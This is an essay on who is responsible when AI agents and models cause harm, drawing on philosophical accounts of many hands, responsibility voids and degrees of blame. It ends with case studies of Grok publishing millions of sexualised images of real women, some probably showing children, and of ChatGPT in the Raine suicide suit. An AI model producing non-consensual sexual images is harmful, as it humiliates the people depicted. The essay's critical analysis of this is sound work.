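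If models turned out to be sentient, sanctions might affect them. We would then have to decide whether to sanction the copy that caused the harm or the thousands of identical copies that might have done the same.

The agent cannot compensate the supplier because it owns nothing, and any payments it can make come from the shop's money. The law could change this, since companies are not human either but can own property and pay damages. A legislature might require every agent to have its own fund. But the developer or the deployer would have to put money into it, and if their losses were limited to that amount, they might take less care. The fund would give the agent a sort of liability without making it blameworthy. An airline has already tried something similar, without a fund, when it suggested to a tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

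### Would greater ability change the answers?

Today's agents can do far more than the software these philosophers were writing about. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They plan the work, write and test the code, correct many of their mistakes and pass parts of the job to other agents. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents, but they also warn against dismissing the models as simple statistical processors.

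Engineers call such an agent autonomous because it works without moment-to-moment human direction. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, points out that Kant used the word to mean the capacity of rational beings to give themselves moral law. An agent that works unsupervised for a week has more autonomy in the engineers' sense than one that works for an hour, but it may have none in Kant's sense.

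Fenoglio goes further and argues that a model's ability is irrelevant to whether it can be accountable. Being accountable means having a position in a practice where other people can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements. A language model has no such position, so accountability does not pass to it along with the task. Assuming that it does is more dangerous when the model is more powerful.

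This seems right about today's models, but the argument is less decisive than it looks. Fenoglio acknowledges that no evidence about a system's behaviour could meet this criterion, so nothing a model did could count against the conclusion. Yet people do consider ability when deciding whom to hold accountable. We hold adults, but not toddlers, to their promises because adults understand what they are promising. Ability is probably necessary for accountability, even if it is not enough. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the position that today's models lack.

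Greater ability is most likely to change the answer about reasons, out of the three. If an agent could reliably report why it acted, remember that explanation and abide by it in later tasks, others could hold it to what it had said, although it might still be pursuing someone else's goals. Ability matters less to sanctions, since even a very capable agent may have nothing to lose. It hardly matters to compensation, because an agent that earned money for the shop would still own none of it unless the law changed.

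An agent's greater ability does affect people's duties. The longer it can work unsupervised, the more damage it can do before anyone notices, so the developer and the shop need to take more precautions before they start it.

### Giving the model a duty

Hyungrae Noh, a philosopher at Pusan National University in South Korea, argues for including AI systems in a shared account of responsibility. EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility* summarises his November 2025 paper. Noh agrees that AI systems do not meet the usual conditions for blame, because they do not understand the moral significance of what they do, have no subjective experience or intentions, and often cannot explain themselves.

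But Noh thinks that if we insist on those conditions, we will find nobody responsible for harm that no one foresaw. Noh turns instead to Floridi's idea that people have a duty to monitor AI systems, modify them, and disconnect or delete them when necessary. This duty extends to the AI systems themselves if they are autonomous enough.

This is a forward-looking responsibility, so the objections to blaming a model do not rule it out. It is also attractive in practice, because an agent that detects a server slowing down could stop copying within seconds, long before anyone at the shop noticed. But if the agent carried on, the supplier would gain little from learning that the agent had neglected its duty. It would still have to ask the developer why the agent did not stop, or the shop why nobody was watching. The supplier would be no worse off if we said instead that the developer has a duty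 to build an agent that stops.

Another danger is that companies would treat the agent's duty as a replacement for their own. Timaite and Castelle argue that companies may have an incentive to encourage people to attribute agency to models, because this can shift blame from the company to the model. Noh's account does not invite this, since in it people and AI systems share the duty. To keep the duty shared, the shop and the developer could name a person who must step in whenever the agent misses a check they assigned to it.

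## Can responsibility be shared among many without some of it disappearing?

If a model cannot deserve blame, any blame for its output has to fall on people and companies. If that blame were a fixed amount divided among everyone who contributed to the harm, each extra contributor would reduce the others' shares. A developer with dozens of suppliers, partners and customers would then have little to answer for, and a victim might find nobody whose share was large enough to justify a complaint.

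Picturing responsibility as a pie to be divided could mislead us in two ways. Part of the responsibility might belong to nobody, so the slices would not add up to the whole. Or one person's responsibility might not shrink when others are responsible too. For example, a mother's duty to feed her child does not halve the father's duty.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, in writing about governments. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, quote his explanation that so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" for the result.

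The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, listing many hands as the first of four barriers to accountability. The others were the excuse that software always has bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies' practice of owning software without accepting liability for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), who include Nissenbaum, revisit her argument for machine learning. All four barriers could arise in example B, where a recruiting assistant gives lower scores to applicants with certain names. The software firm could blame the developer, call the pattern a known flaw of language models, say that the assistant produced the scores, and cite a licence that disclaims responsibility.

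The term "many hands" covers two different problems. Sometimes somebody is to blame, but outsiders cannot find out who did what. In other cases they know who did what, but nobody did anything bad enough to account for the harm. Responsibility is missing only in the second case, and whether that matters depends on why we wanted it. If we want to prevent the next harm, it may be enough for one capable person to take on the duty of preventing it, but that does little for victims who want someone to admit to having wronged them.

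The problem of many hands is much older than learning machines, so the responsibility gap may not be new. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the gap is one of two familiar problems, depending on what sort of agent an AI system is. If the system is a moral agent that can be responsible, Llorca Albareda thinks we should understand it through the idea of a responsible collective, which philosophers already apply to companies. If it is a moral agent that cannot be responsible, or not a moral agent at all, the problem is one of many hands. AI still adds new elements, such as the huge databases and training criteria that somebody has to be responsible for, and the large number of systems in use.

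On this view, the responsibility gap for current models would be a problem of many hands. That explanation fits most commercial products, but it does not fit a programmer who works alone and whose carefully tested agent crashes a supplier's server in a way nobody could have foreseen. There may be nobody to blame in that case, even though only one person was responsible for the agent.

### Responsibility voids

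Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, examine whether responsibility can disappear even when everyone's part is known. They define a responsibility void as an outcome that results from several people's actions although none of them is responsible for it. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if they were capable of acting intentionally and telling right from wrong, helped cause the outcome according to the NESS test that lawyers use, and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it.

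Braham and van Hees's simplest example is two friends who arranged to meet but forgot to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Each is responsible for going where they went, but Braham and van Hees say that neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither place offered a better chance than the other. Yet either friend could have asked beforehand where to meet, so the responsibility void is smaller than it appears. Similarly, two companies that never agreed which of them would test a product for bias can hardly excuse themselves by saying they had to guess.

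A harder case comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. In Duijf and Van De Putte's version, a committee of three decides whether to interview someone for an academic job. The members vote on each of three criteria and invite the candidate if she wins a majority on every one.

| | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Will do her administrative duties? | Should we invite her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
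| Member A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each criterion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The committee invites her although every member thinks she falls short. Pettit holds that no member is responsible if the invitation turns out to be a mistake. Braham and van Hees disagree, because any member could have made the invitation less likely by voting "no" on everything. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that, if members may vote untruthfully, this procedure can never produce a responsibility void, meaning an outcome for which no member is responsible. They also show that some other procedures can.

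It seems harsh to hold committee members responsible for answering honestly when the committee wanted honest answers. It seems more natural to hold responsible whoever chose a procedure that could produce a decision every member opposed. The same applies when a company combines several checks on a model into one decision to release it.

Braham and van Hees have become less confident that responsibility voids, cases where nobody is responsible for a harm, are rare. In a 2009 draft, *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, they said it was too quick to conclude that many hands leave nobody responsible, and in 2011 they argued that voids in committees are unlikely. By 2018 they conceded that their arguments were not very convincing outside committees. They describe one kind of void in which each person has a justified but false belief about the situation. Suppose a developer is certain, with good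 reason, that every app company reviews the pictures its users make, and an app company is certain, also with good reason, that every developer filters them. If both are wrong and a harmful picture gets through, neither is responsible.

They also prove a theorem about how institutions distribute responsibility. We might want a way of making decisions to have three properties:

1. **No dictator:** nobody can force any outcome they like, whatever the others do.
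2. **No voids:** somebody is responsible for every feature of the outcome.
3. **Uniformity:** everyone who is responsible for any feature of the outcome is responsible for the same features.

No procedure can guarantee all three. Braham and van Hees would give up uniformity and accept what they call fragmentation, in which people are responsible for different features of one outcome. For example, a department might be choosing among Ben and Alice, who study social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is tied, and the chair breaks the tie in Ben's favour. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department's hiring a social choice theorist, but not for its hiring a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie.

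The theorem is about idealised decisions, and shows only that a void or fragmentation can occur under any such procedure, not that one always will. Still, fragmentation describes example B well. The developer would answer for what the model learned about names, the software firm for selling scores it had not tested, and the recruiter for relying on them. No responsibility has disappeared, but a rejected applicant must take a different complaint to each. As Braham and van Hees point out, anyone who wants to escape blame can also dispute how much each feature matters.

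### Measuring a causal contribution

*Responsibility and Blame*, a 2004 paper by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, proposes a measure of responsibility that can help show whether it shrinks as more people contribute. A party's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different before this party's act decided the outcome. Someone who did not help cause the outcome scores 0.

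Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If Mr B wins by 6 votes to 5, any of his supporters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If he wins 11–0, five other people would have had to switch before one more switch could change the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If there are 1001 voters and he wins 1001–0, each scores 1/501.

We can apply this to example A, in which a user of a photo-editing app makes a fake nude picture of a colleague. Suppose, for simplicity, that the developer could have built a filter into the image model and the app company, as deployer, could have had someone review pictures before users received them, but neither did.

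Suppose first that either safeguard would have stopped the picture. The developer's filter would have prevented it even without a review. The outcome therefore depended on the developer's omission without anything else having to change, so k is 0 and the developer scores 1. The app company scores 1 for its missing review by the same reasoning. The user also scores 1, because there would have been no picture without the request.

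Now suppose the filter could only have flagged suspicious pictures, and the reviewer would have looked only at flagged ones. Stopping the picture would have required both safeguards. The filter could have changed the outcome only if one other thing, the review, had also been different, so k is 1 and the developer scores 1/2, as does the app company. The user still scores 1.

Longer chains work the same way. If stopping the picture required n safeguards and all n were missing, each one would have worked only with the other n − 1 in place, so whoever left one out has a responsibility score of 1/n.

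| What it would have taken to stop the picture | User | Developer | App company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either the filter or the review | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both the filter and the review | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All of n safeguards, each the job of a different party | 1 | 1/n | 1/n |

Adding more parties does not by itself lower anyone's score. If ten companies could each have stopped the picture alone and none did, all ten score 1. If any m of the missing safeguards would have been enough, each company scores 1/m, regardless of how many companies there are. The user's score stays at 1 however many companies fail to intervene. The scores also have no fixed total, adding up to 3 in the first row and 2 in the others.

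Responsibility scores fall only when safeguards depend on one another, and companies often decide whether to design them that way. If a company replaces one effective check with ten that must all succeed, the score for neglecting a check falls from 1 to 1/10. Whoever designed that arrangement should be able to explain it.

The pattern can look backwards because these parties contributed by leaving something out. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. If either rock alone would have broken it, Chockler and Halpern give each thrower a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it took both rocks, each gets 1. The missing filter and the missing review in the first row match the second case, because the harm needed both omissions.

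These numbers also depend on what counts as a cause. Chockler and Halpern assume that a cause makes a difference to the outcome. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* discusses the philosopher Sara Bernstein's observation that other theories can reverse the ranking. If causing something means transferring energy to it, a thrower whose rock could break the bottle alone contributes more than one whose rock could break it only with another's.

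### What happens if we do cut the pie

A rival measure divides a fixed total of responsibility. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what a group achieves among its members. Each member's share depends on how often their arrival changes the outcome, counted across every order in which the members could join the group.

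In example A, we can use this measure to compare the parties' power to prevent the picture. If any of the three could have prevented it alone, whoever comes first makes the difference, so each gets 1/3. If the user could have prevented it alone but the companies only by using both safeguards, the user gets 2/3 and each company 1/6. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degree, this measure takes account of every group to which a party belongs. The paper gives a case in which players 1 and 3 are jointly responsible for an outcome, as are players 2 and 3. Chockler and Halpern's degree is 1/2 for all three, although player 3 belongs to both pairs.

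As a measure of blame, though, the Shapley value has an unacceptable result. If only the user could have stopped the picture, the user would get all the blame. If ten companies could each have stopped it too, the user would get 1/11 of it. Yet the user did the same thing with the same knowledge in both cases, and the colleague has just as much reason to be angry. This division might help companies split a bill, although courts can sometimes let a victim recover the whole loss from one of several wrongdoers.

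### From causal scores to blame

Chockler and Halpern leave intentions and the agent's available alternatives out of their definitions. They do not claim to measure moral responsibility, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. The user and the developer both score 1 in the first row of the table, although the user knew whose picture it was and the developer had never heard of the colleague.

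The score also depends on what others do. Suppose both safeguards are needed to stop the picture, and the app company leaves out its review. The company scores 1 if the developer built the filter, but only 1/2 if the developer left that out too. It would be strange to blame the app company less because somebody else was also careless.

They therefore define blame separately, by what the agent believed before acting. To find the degree of blame, we take the degree of responsibility the agent would have in each situation the agent thought possible, multiply it by the probability the agent gave that situation, and add up the results. In one of their examples, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. But each thought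 there was a one in ten chance that he would be the killer, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Trusting someone else to be careful is an excuse only if their care would have been enough on its own. Suppose the developer in example A assumes that some user will ask for a sexual fake, and thinks it 90 per cent likely that the app company reviews pictures. If either the filter or the review would be enough to prevent the harm, leaving out the filter matters only if there is no review, so the developer's degree of blame is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If both are needed, the same belief increases the developer's blame, because the filter would probably be the only safeguard missing. The degree of blame is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95.

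If either safeguard would have been enough to prevent the picture, and the app company is equally confident about the filter, each company's degree of blame is 0.1. If both were completely confident, it would be 0, as in the void that Braham and van Hees describe. So blame can disappear between two parties even when neither's causal contribution has shrunk.

The knowledge condition for blame also covers what an agent should have known, and Chockler and Halpern can allow for this by using the beliefs the agent ought to have had. A doctor unaware of a drug's well-documented dangers has a degree of blame of 0 for a patient's death when judged by the doctor's actual beliefs, but a high one when judged by the beliefs the doctor should have had. Similarly, if the developer should have known that only one app company in five reviews its pictures, its degree of blame in the either-or case rises from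 0.1 to 0.8. Few real companies could put reliable numbers on such beliefs, but the calculation still shows that the developer's excuse depends on whether it had good reason to expect a review, not on how many other companies were involved.

### Making everyone fully responsible

Another way to keep responsibility from disappearing is to hold everyone fully responsible. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, proposes this for harm that arises from many morally neutral actions. If Alice intends one thing and Bob another, and their actions together cause a third, it does not follow that either of them intended the third. Judging people only by their intentions would therefore leave nobody responsible for it.

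His method borrows from the way neural networks are trained, by passing the error in the output back through the network to adjust the connections. We would identify the harm and everyone whose actions helped cause it, then treat each of them as fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. They would change their behaviour, and we would repeat the process until the outcome was acceptable. Anyone could escape responsibility by showing they were not involved. Everyone would have to know the rule in advance, and know that the others knew it, so that they would restrain themselves and one another.

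Floridi illustrates the method with two Dutch court cases. Dutch law let two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court held that when a third cyclist joins a pair, all three are entirely responsible, because any of them can easily end the violation. An earlier case, from 1931, involved a rule that let up to three boats moor side by side on a river. When a fourth joined them, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the others could not easily move.

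Floridi accepts that the proposal is sometimes unfair to people who did nothing wrong, and calls such cases tragic. In other cases, he thinks the advance warning makes up for much of the unfairness. He says the aim is to prevent harm rather than to blame or punish. This makes the proposal more reasonable but less radical, since what he calls full moral responsibility then works largely as a duty to do better in future. An applicant in example B could use the proposal to demand that the software firm test its assistant from now on, but not to conclude that the firm deserved blame for the scores the assistant had already produced.

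Floridi also admits that careful people may bear most of the burden. Some cyclists might stop riding in pairs, while a reckless one forces others to drop back. If using a common resource even once made someone fully responsible for exhausting it, people might not use it at all. He suggests incentives and something like insurance to encourage people to take reasonable risks. A small charity might well need that encouragement to use a language model if it would otherwise be as responsible as the developer for everything the model did.

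He expects more caution when more people are responsible, because some of them are likely to speak up. But there could also be less caution, since each of ten companies might assume that one of the others had done the testing, even if all ten knew they were fully responsible. The two Dutch cases offer a better guide than the default rule. The judges looked at who could easily have put things right. In example B, that points to the software firm, which could have tested for bias before selling the product.

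### Too many people to ask

Kiener thinks AI leaves us with too much responsibility rather than too little, though he means answerability, not blame. He builds on Duff's idea that people must answer even for faultless accidents, and holds that people are answerable for a harm if they helped cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

Kiener's model is a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over and kills a child through bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you promised to take your children to the beach and could not, you still have your reason for taking them, so you should do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, a driver who has failed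 to avoid hitting a child should face the parents, explain what happened and assure them that he took care.

Kiener then replaces the driver with software. Carol programs a self-driving car to speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must both answer for it, and so must any engineers, testers and regulators who contributed to it.

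Kiener rejects the idea that responsibility is divided into shares, quoting the philosopher Michael Zimmerman: "responsibility is not to be cut up, like a pie". Zimmerman distinguishes being fully responsible from being solely responsible. The presence of another wrongdoer is not an excuse, so it cannot reduce anyone's responsibility. Kiener allows that blame may vary with the size of a causal contribution, but holds that a person either has to answer or does not. He also distinguishes causing part of an outcome from partly causing it. If it takes two assassins' bullets to kill someone, each assassin partly caused the whole death rather than causing half of it.

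There may be too many answerable people for a victim to question them all, but Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. One solution he suggests is for someone to volunteer. If the software firm in example B announced that it would answer for every score its assistant produced, applicants could go to the firm without treating it unfairly.

A company could abuse this by volunteering the wrong person. AIhub describes the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a position whose occupant absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, just as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A junior recruiter would be in this position if the employer named them as the person responsible for the assistant's scores but gave them no power to change or ignore those scores.

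Kiener's worry about minor contributors comes partly from his assumption that everyone who takes part in developing or using an AI system has a duty to guard against the harm it may do. A worker who spent a week labelling holiday photographs for the image model could not have prevented a fake nude, and so can hardly have had a duty to prevent one. If we leave out everyone in that position, far fewer people have to answer for the harm. It is also not arbitrary to start with those who could most easily have prevented it. Kiener himself says that it may be appropriate to approach people with a higher degree of responsibility first.

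The other objection to his view is that answers are not enough. If fifty people explain themselves to a rejected applicant, and each admits to a small and understandable oversight, the applicant may still feel that nobody has accepted any blame. Kiener replies that once we have a fair and workable way of making people answer, it is unclear why we would still need blame, except where the answers reveal that someone was at fault. This reply dismisses blame too quickly, because an explanation does not remove the grievance of someone who lost a job interview to carelessness, and may be what shows that the grievance is justified.

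A software firm that skipped a simple test for bias would be seriously at fault even if forty-nine other parties had also made mistakes. Every party's share of the blame is small only if all fifty oversights were minor. In that case the applicant should ask who divided the work so finely that no one could notice the bias. A manager who did so without making anyone responsible for checking the finished product committed more than a minor oversight.

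## Who answers when a user makes a model do harm?

Some harms have an obvious culprit. In example A, a user makes a fake nude picture of a colleague, and the companies behind the app can say that the idea was entirely the user's. In January 2026, many people did much the same in public with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Musk responded by warning the users. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had pointed to misuse of ChatGPT in its response to a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

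### The images on X

Grok has its own account on X, which xAI (now part of SpaceX and called SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI) owned at the time. A user can ask the account to alter someone's photograph, and Grok then posts the result publicly. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Many users had asked it to undress women and children in real photographs.

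The Times used two AI models to examine 525,000 of the images, one to find pictures of women and the other to identify which of those were sexual. Journalists then checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41 per cent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 12,995 as sexualised and 101 of these as probably showing children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying these proportions to the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period gives about three million sexualised images, about 23,000 of them probably showing children.

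The nonprofit's total is higher partly because it included men and children, and it counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. The nonprofit has been in a legal fight with Musk since 2023, but the Times used a separate method and still found well over a million images. The figure for children is less certain, because even if the analysts classified every picture correctly, the 101 images of children in the sample could mean anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000 overall. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out that the nonprofit did not assess whether people had consented to the edits. Some users were presumably editing pictures of themselves, so nobody knows how many of the three million images wronged someone.

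### What the company said and changed

On 2 January India's information technology ministry ordered X to remove obscene and unlawful content, according to LexisNexis' *Grok user making illegal content will suffer same consequence* (2026). VOI's *Ask Grok to Create Sexual Content, Elon Musk Warns Users* describes Musk's reply the next day to a post that compared blaming Grok to blaming a pen for bad writing. He wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X's safety account repeated the warning and promised to suspend offenders. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that X announced no change to Grok itself.

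On 8 January X restricted Grok's image creation on its platform to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later, X said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private.

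In early February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented. A later Reuters story, carried by Claims Journal as *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), repeats this finding. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) relayed a report that explicit fakes were still on the platform.

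### Who had left what to whom

To trace the case, we can list the people and things involved and ask what others had left each of them to do.

| Person or thing | What others left to it |
|---|---|
| Grok's image model | Altering the photograph, which would otherwise take a skilled retoucher |
| Standing instructions and filters | Refusing harmful requests while nobody at xAI was watching |
| Grok's account on X | Publishing the picture, which users would otherwise have had to do from their own accounts |
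| xAI's safety staff | Preventing major harms across the whole service |
| Users | Choosing the photograph, and making sure that the person in it agreed |

On X, unlike in example A, Grok's account did the posting, so the company's own product published the pictures as well as making them.

xAI also left it to users to make sure that the people in the photographs consented, although a user who wants to humiliate someone has no reason to ask them. Grok's published instructions made this worse. They prohibited help with child sexual abuse material, and gave that rule priority over all others. But they also told Grok to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women, as Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* reports. There is a sensible reason for such an instruction, since people often call adult women girls, and a chatbot that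 suspects everyone is tiresome to use. But even a user with good intentions cannot consent on behalf of the person in the photograph. The instruction's writers seem to have been thinking about the assumed user and to have forgotten the person affected.

The order of events helps show which of these links made a difference. The Times connects the surge to Musk's bikini picture, although Grok's image editing had been open to all users only since December and might have become popular anyway. Musk's warning to users did not stop the surge, which continued for days. Output fell when X changed who could use the feature, and the bikini pictures mostly stopped when X restricted what its account would make, though neither step depended on users behaving better.

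The payment rule was an odd safeguard, however, because paying users could keep making the same pictures. Virginia's attorney general later argued that the rule "simply made that generation profitable" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, Associated Press).

### What each party could control and what each knew

Most of the users who had a model undress strangers in photographs have no excuse. They could have left the photograph alone, and they knew that it showed a real person who had not consented. The users who did it to children are even more to blame. A user who edited a picture of a willing friend did nothing wrong, and someone who asked for a silly costume and got something explicit is more to blame for leaving the picture up than for making it.

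xAI and X had a great deal of control. They decided who could use the editing feature, what it would refuse and whether the results appeared in public. The January changes show that they could alter all of this within days. They did not have complete control, since some users will always find a way round a filter, but they could have launched the feature with the limits they added later.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a May 2025 article by the news site 404 Media about Grok publicly removing women's clothes in images on X. So the companies should have expected such requests seven months before they gave everyone an easy way to edit images. By 2 January they also had an order from the Indian government, and on 5 January AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported that 53 per cent of a sample of more than 20,000 images showed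 people in minimal clothing. X left the feature open to everyone until 8 January. The companies are hardest to excuse for those last six days, because they no longer had to foresee the misuse and could see it in what Grok's account was posting.

X could also have discovered the danger through its own risk assessments. European Union law requires very large platforms to identify the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and that one of them called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it. If that is right, the companies cannot use their ignorance as an excuse, because it resulted from omitting a required assessment.

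Musk's position is similar to his companies', except that he also helped popularize the feature. A picture of himself in a bikini wronged nobody, but the requests that followed gave him a reason to check what the feature was doing. Lawfare quotes him as saying on 14 January that he was not "aware of any naked underage" images. Even if true, this answers only the narrowest version of the complaint, since most of the pictures showed adult women and many of the people in them wore bikinis.

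The safety staff may be the least blameworthy people at xAI. Vergnolle cites reports of internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. A team that small could hardly have prevented major harms among so many users. The managers who set its size should explain why they thought it was enough.

### Why blaming the user does not clear the company

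A user who made a fake nude deserves blame for intending to sexualise a particular person without her consent. The company deserves blame for offering a quick and public way to do this to anyone, when it knew or should have known that people would use it. It did not intend to sexualise her, and most of its staff had never heard of her.

The user and the company commit different wrongs. If one user had decided not to make a picture, one woman would have been spared, but the other pictures would still have appeared. Only the company could have prevented most of them at once. A user can have done something worse to his victim than the company did, and the company can still have more to answer for overall.

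A respectable argument on the other side is that we do not usually blame people for giving others an opportunity to do wrong. A shop that sells kitchen knives is not to blame for a stabbing, because the customer freely chose to stab someone. If we held shopkeepers responsible for everything their customers decided to do, nobody could sell knives, and we would be treating customers as if they could not make their own decisions.

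But this argument depends on the shopkeeper's ignorance. If a customer said he wanted the knife to hurt his wife, the shopkeeper should refuse to sell it, even though the customer would still be making a free choice. Many of Grok's users stated their purpose as openly, by asking for a named or pictured woman without her clothes. A filter is needed only because some users will make such requests, so their wrongdoing cannot excuse the company for failing to provide one, any more than burglars excuse a landlord who leaves the front door of a block of flats broken for months.

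xAI's later statements depend on the same mistake. Responding to Virginia's lawsuit, the company said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok's image tool, and that people who try to create such material should be prosecuted. They should be, but if a plain request was enough, these users had not found a way round anything.

### The dispute in court

Jess Asato, a British MP who had criticised Musk and Grok, is suing the company at the High Court in London over sexualised images that users made of her, including a video showing preparations for a sexual assault. Claims Journal reports that the company's written defence of October 2026 relies on two arguments. One is that reasonable viewers would recognise the pictures it left online as fictitious, so they could not breach her privacy. On this argument, she suffered no wrong of the kind she alleges, whoever made the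 pictures. The argument is a weak answer to a moral complaint, because a picture can humiliate someone even when everybody knows it is fake.

The other argument is about who should answer. In response to Asato's data protection claim, the company says that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". That is true, but Asato replies that the company has admitted to building the model, rewriting users' requests to add graphic details and publishing the results from an account it controls. If she is right about the rewriting, the users did not fully determine the content of the pictures. They would still be to blame for asking, but the company would have to explain the details it added.

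Meanwhile, in July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms of service. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, calls this the other side of the argument that the company faces in its own defence. A company can consistently blame a user and deny that it was careless, but a win in Texas would show little about whether xAI's safeguards were adequate. It also would not compensate the people in the pictures, because xAI is seeking damages for itself.

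Virginia and Oregon sued the company, X and SpaceX on 23 November 2026 under consumer protection laws. Virginia accuses them of removing standard safeguards to attract users, promoting a "spicy mode" and misleading the public about the January changes. It seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation. In California, women who say Grok users made sexual deepfakes of them have filed a proposed class action. A federal judge has refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

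Regulators have not settled the matter either. Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. It welcomed the new restrictions X announced that month but continued the investigation. The restrictions did not cover Grok's app and website, and Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom has warned that the law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots. The European Commission was still investigating at the beginning of December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

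### Raine v. OpenAI

In the Grok case, users harmed other people, but OpenAI has also cited misuse in its defence when the user was the person who died. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had helped their son plan his suicide. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its response that November, quoted by TechSpot, the company attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot.

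OpenAI pointed out that its terms require users to follow its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm (PC Gamer). It also argued that Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services and people he trusted (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

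"Misuse" means something different when the user is a suicidal teenager. The Grok users who undressed strangers in images wronged those strangers, but a teenager who breaks a rule about self-harm has not wronged the company in any way that matters. If the rule has a good purpose, it is to protect people like him. A hospital could not meet its duty to a suicidal patient by having him sign a promise not to hurt himself. OpenAI's duty to its users is presumably narrower than a hospital's, but a rule in its terms of use is no better a substitute for care.

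The rule also makes it difficult to call the use unforeseeable, since a company cannot prohibit something it has not thought of. OpenAI has a stronger argument that it tried to prevent the harm, because more than 100 referrals to help are evidence of a real safeguard. But the referrals also suggest that the system kept detecting signs of danger, which raises the question of whether something other than another referral should have followed.

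After the family sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents whose child may be in distress. This shows that more precautions were possible, but not that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT without them. Companies often learn from a death what they could not reasonably have known before, and treating every new safeguard as an admission of negligence would discourage them from adding more.

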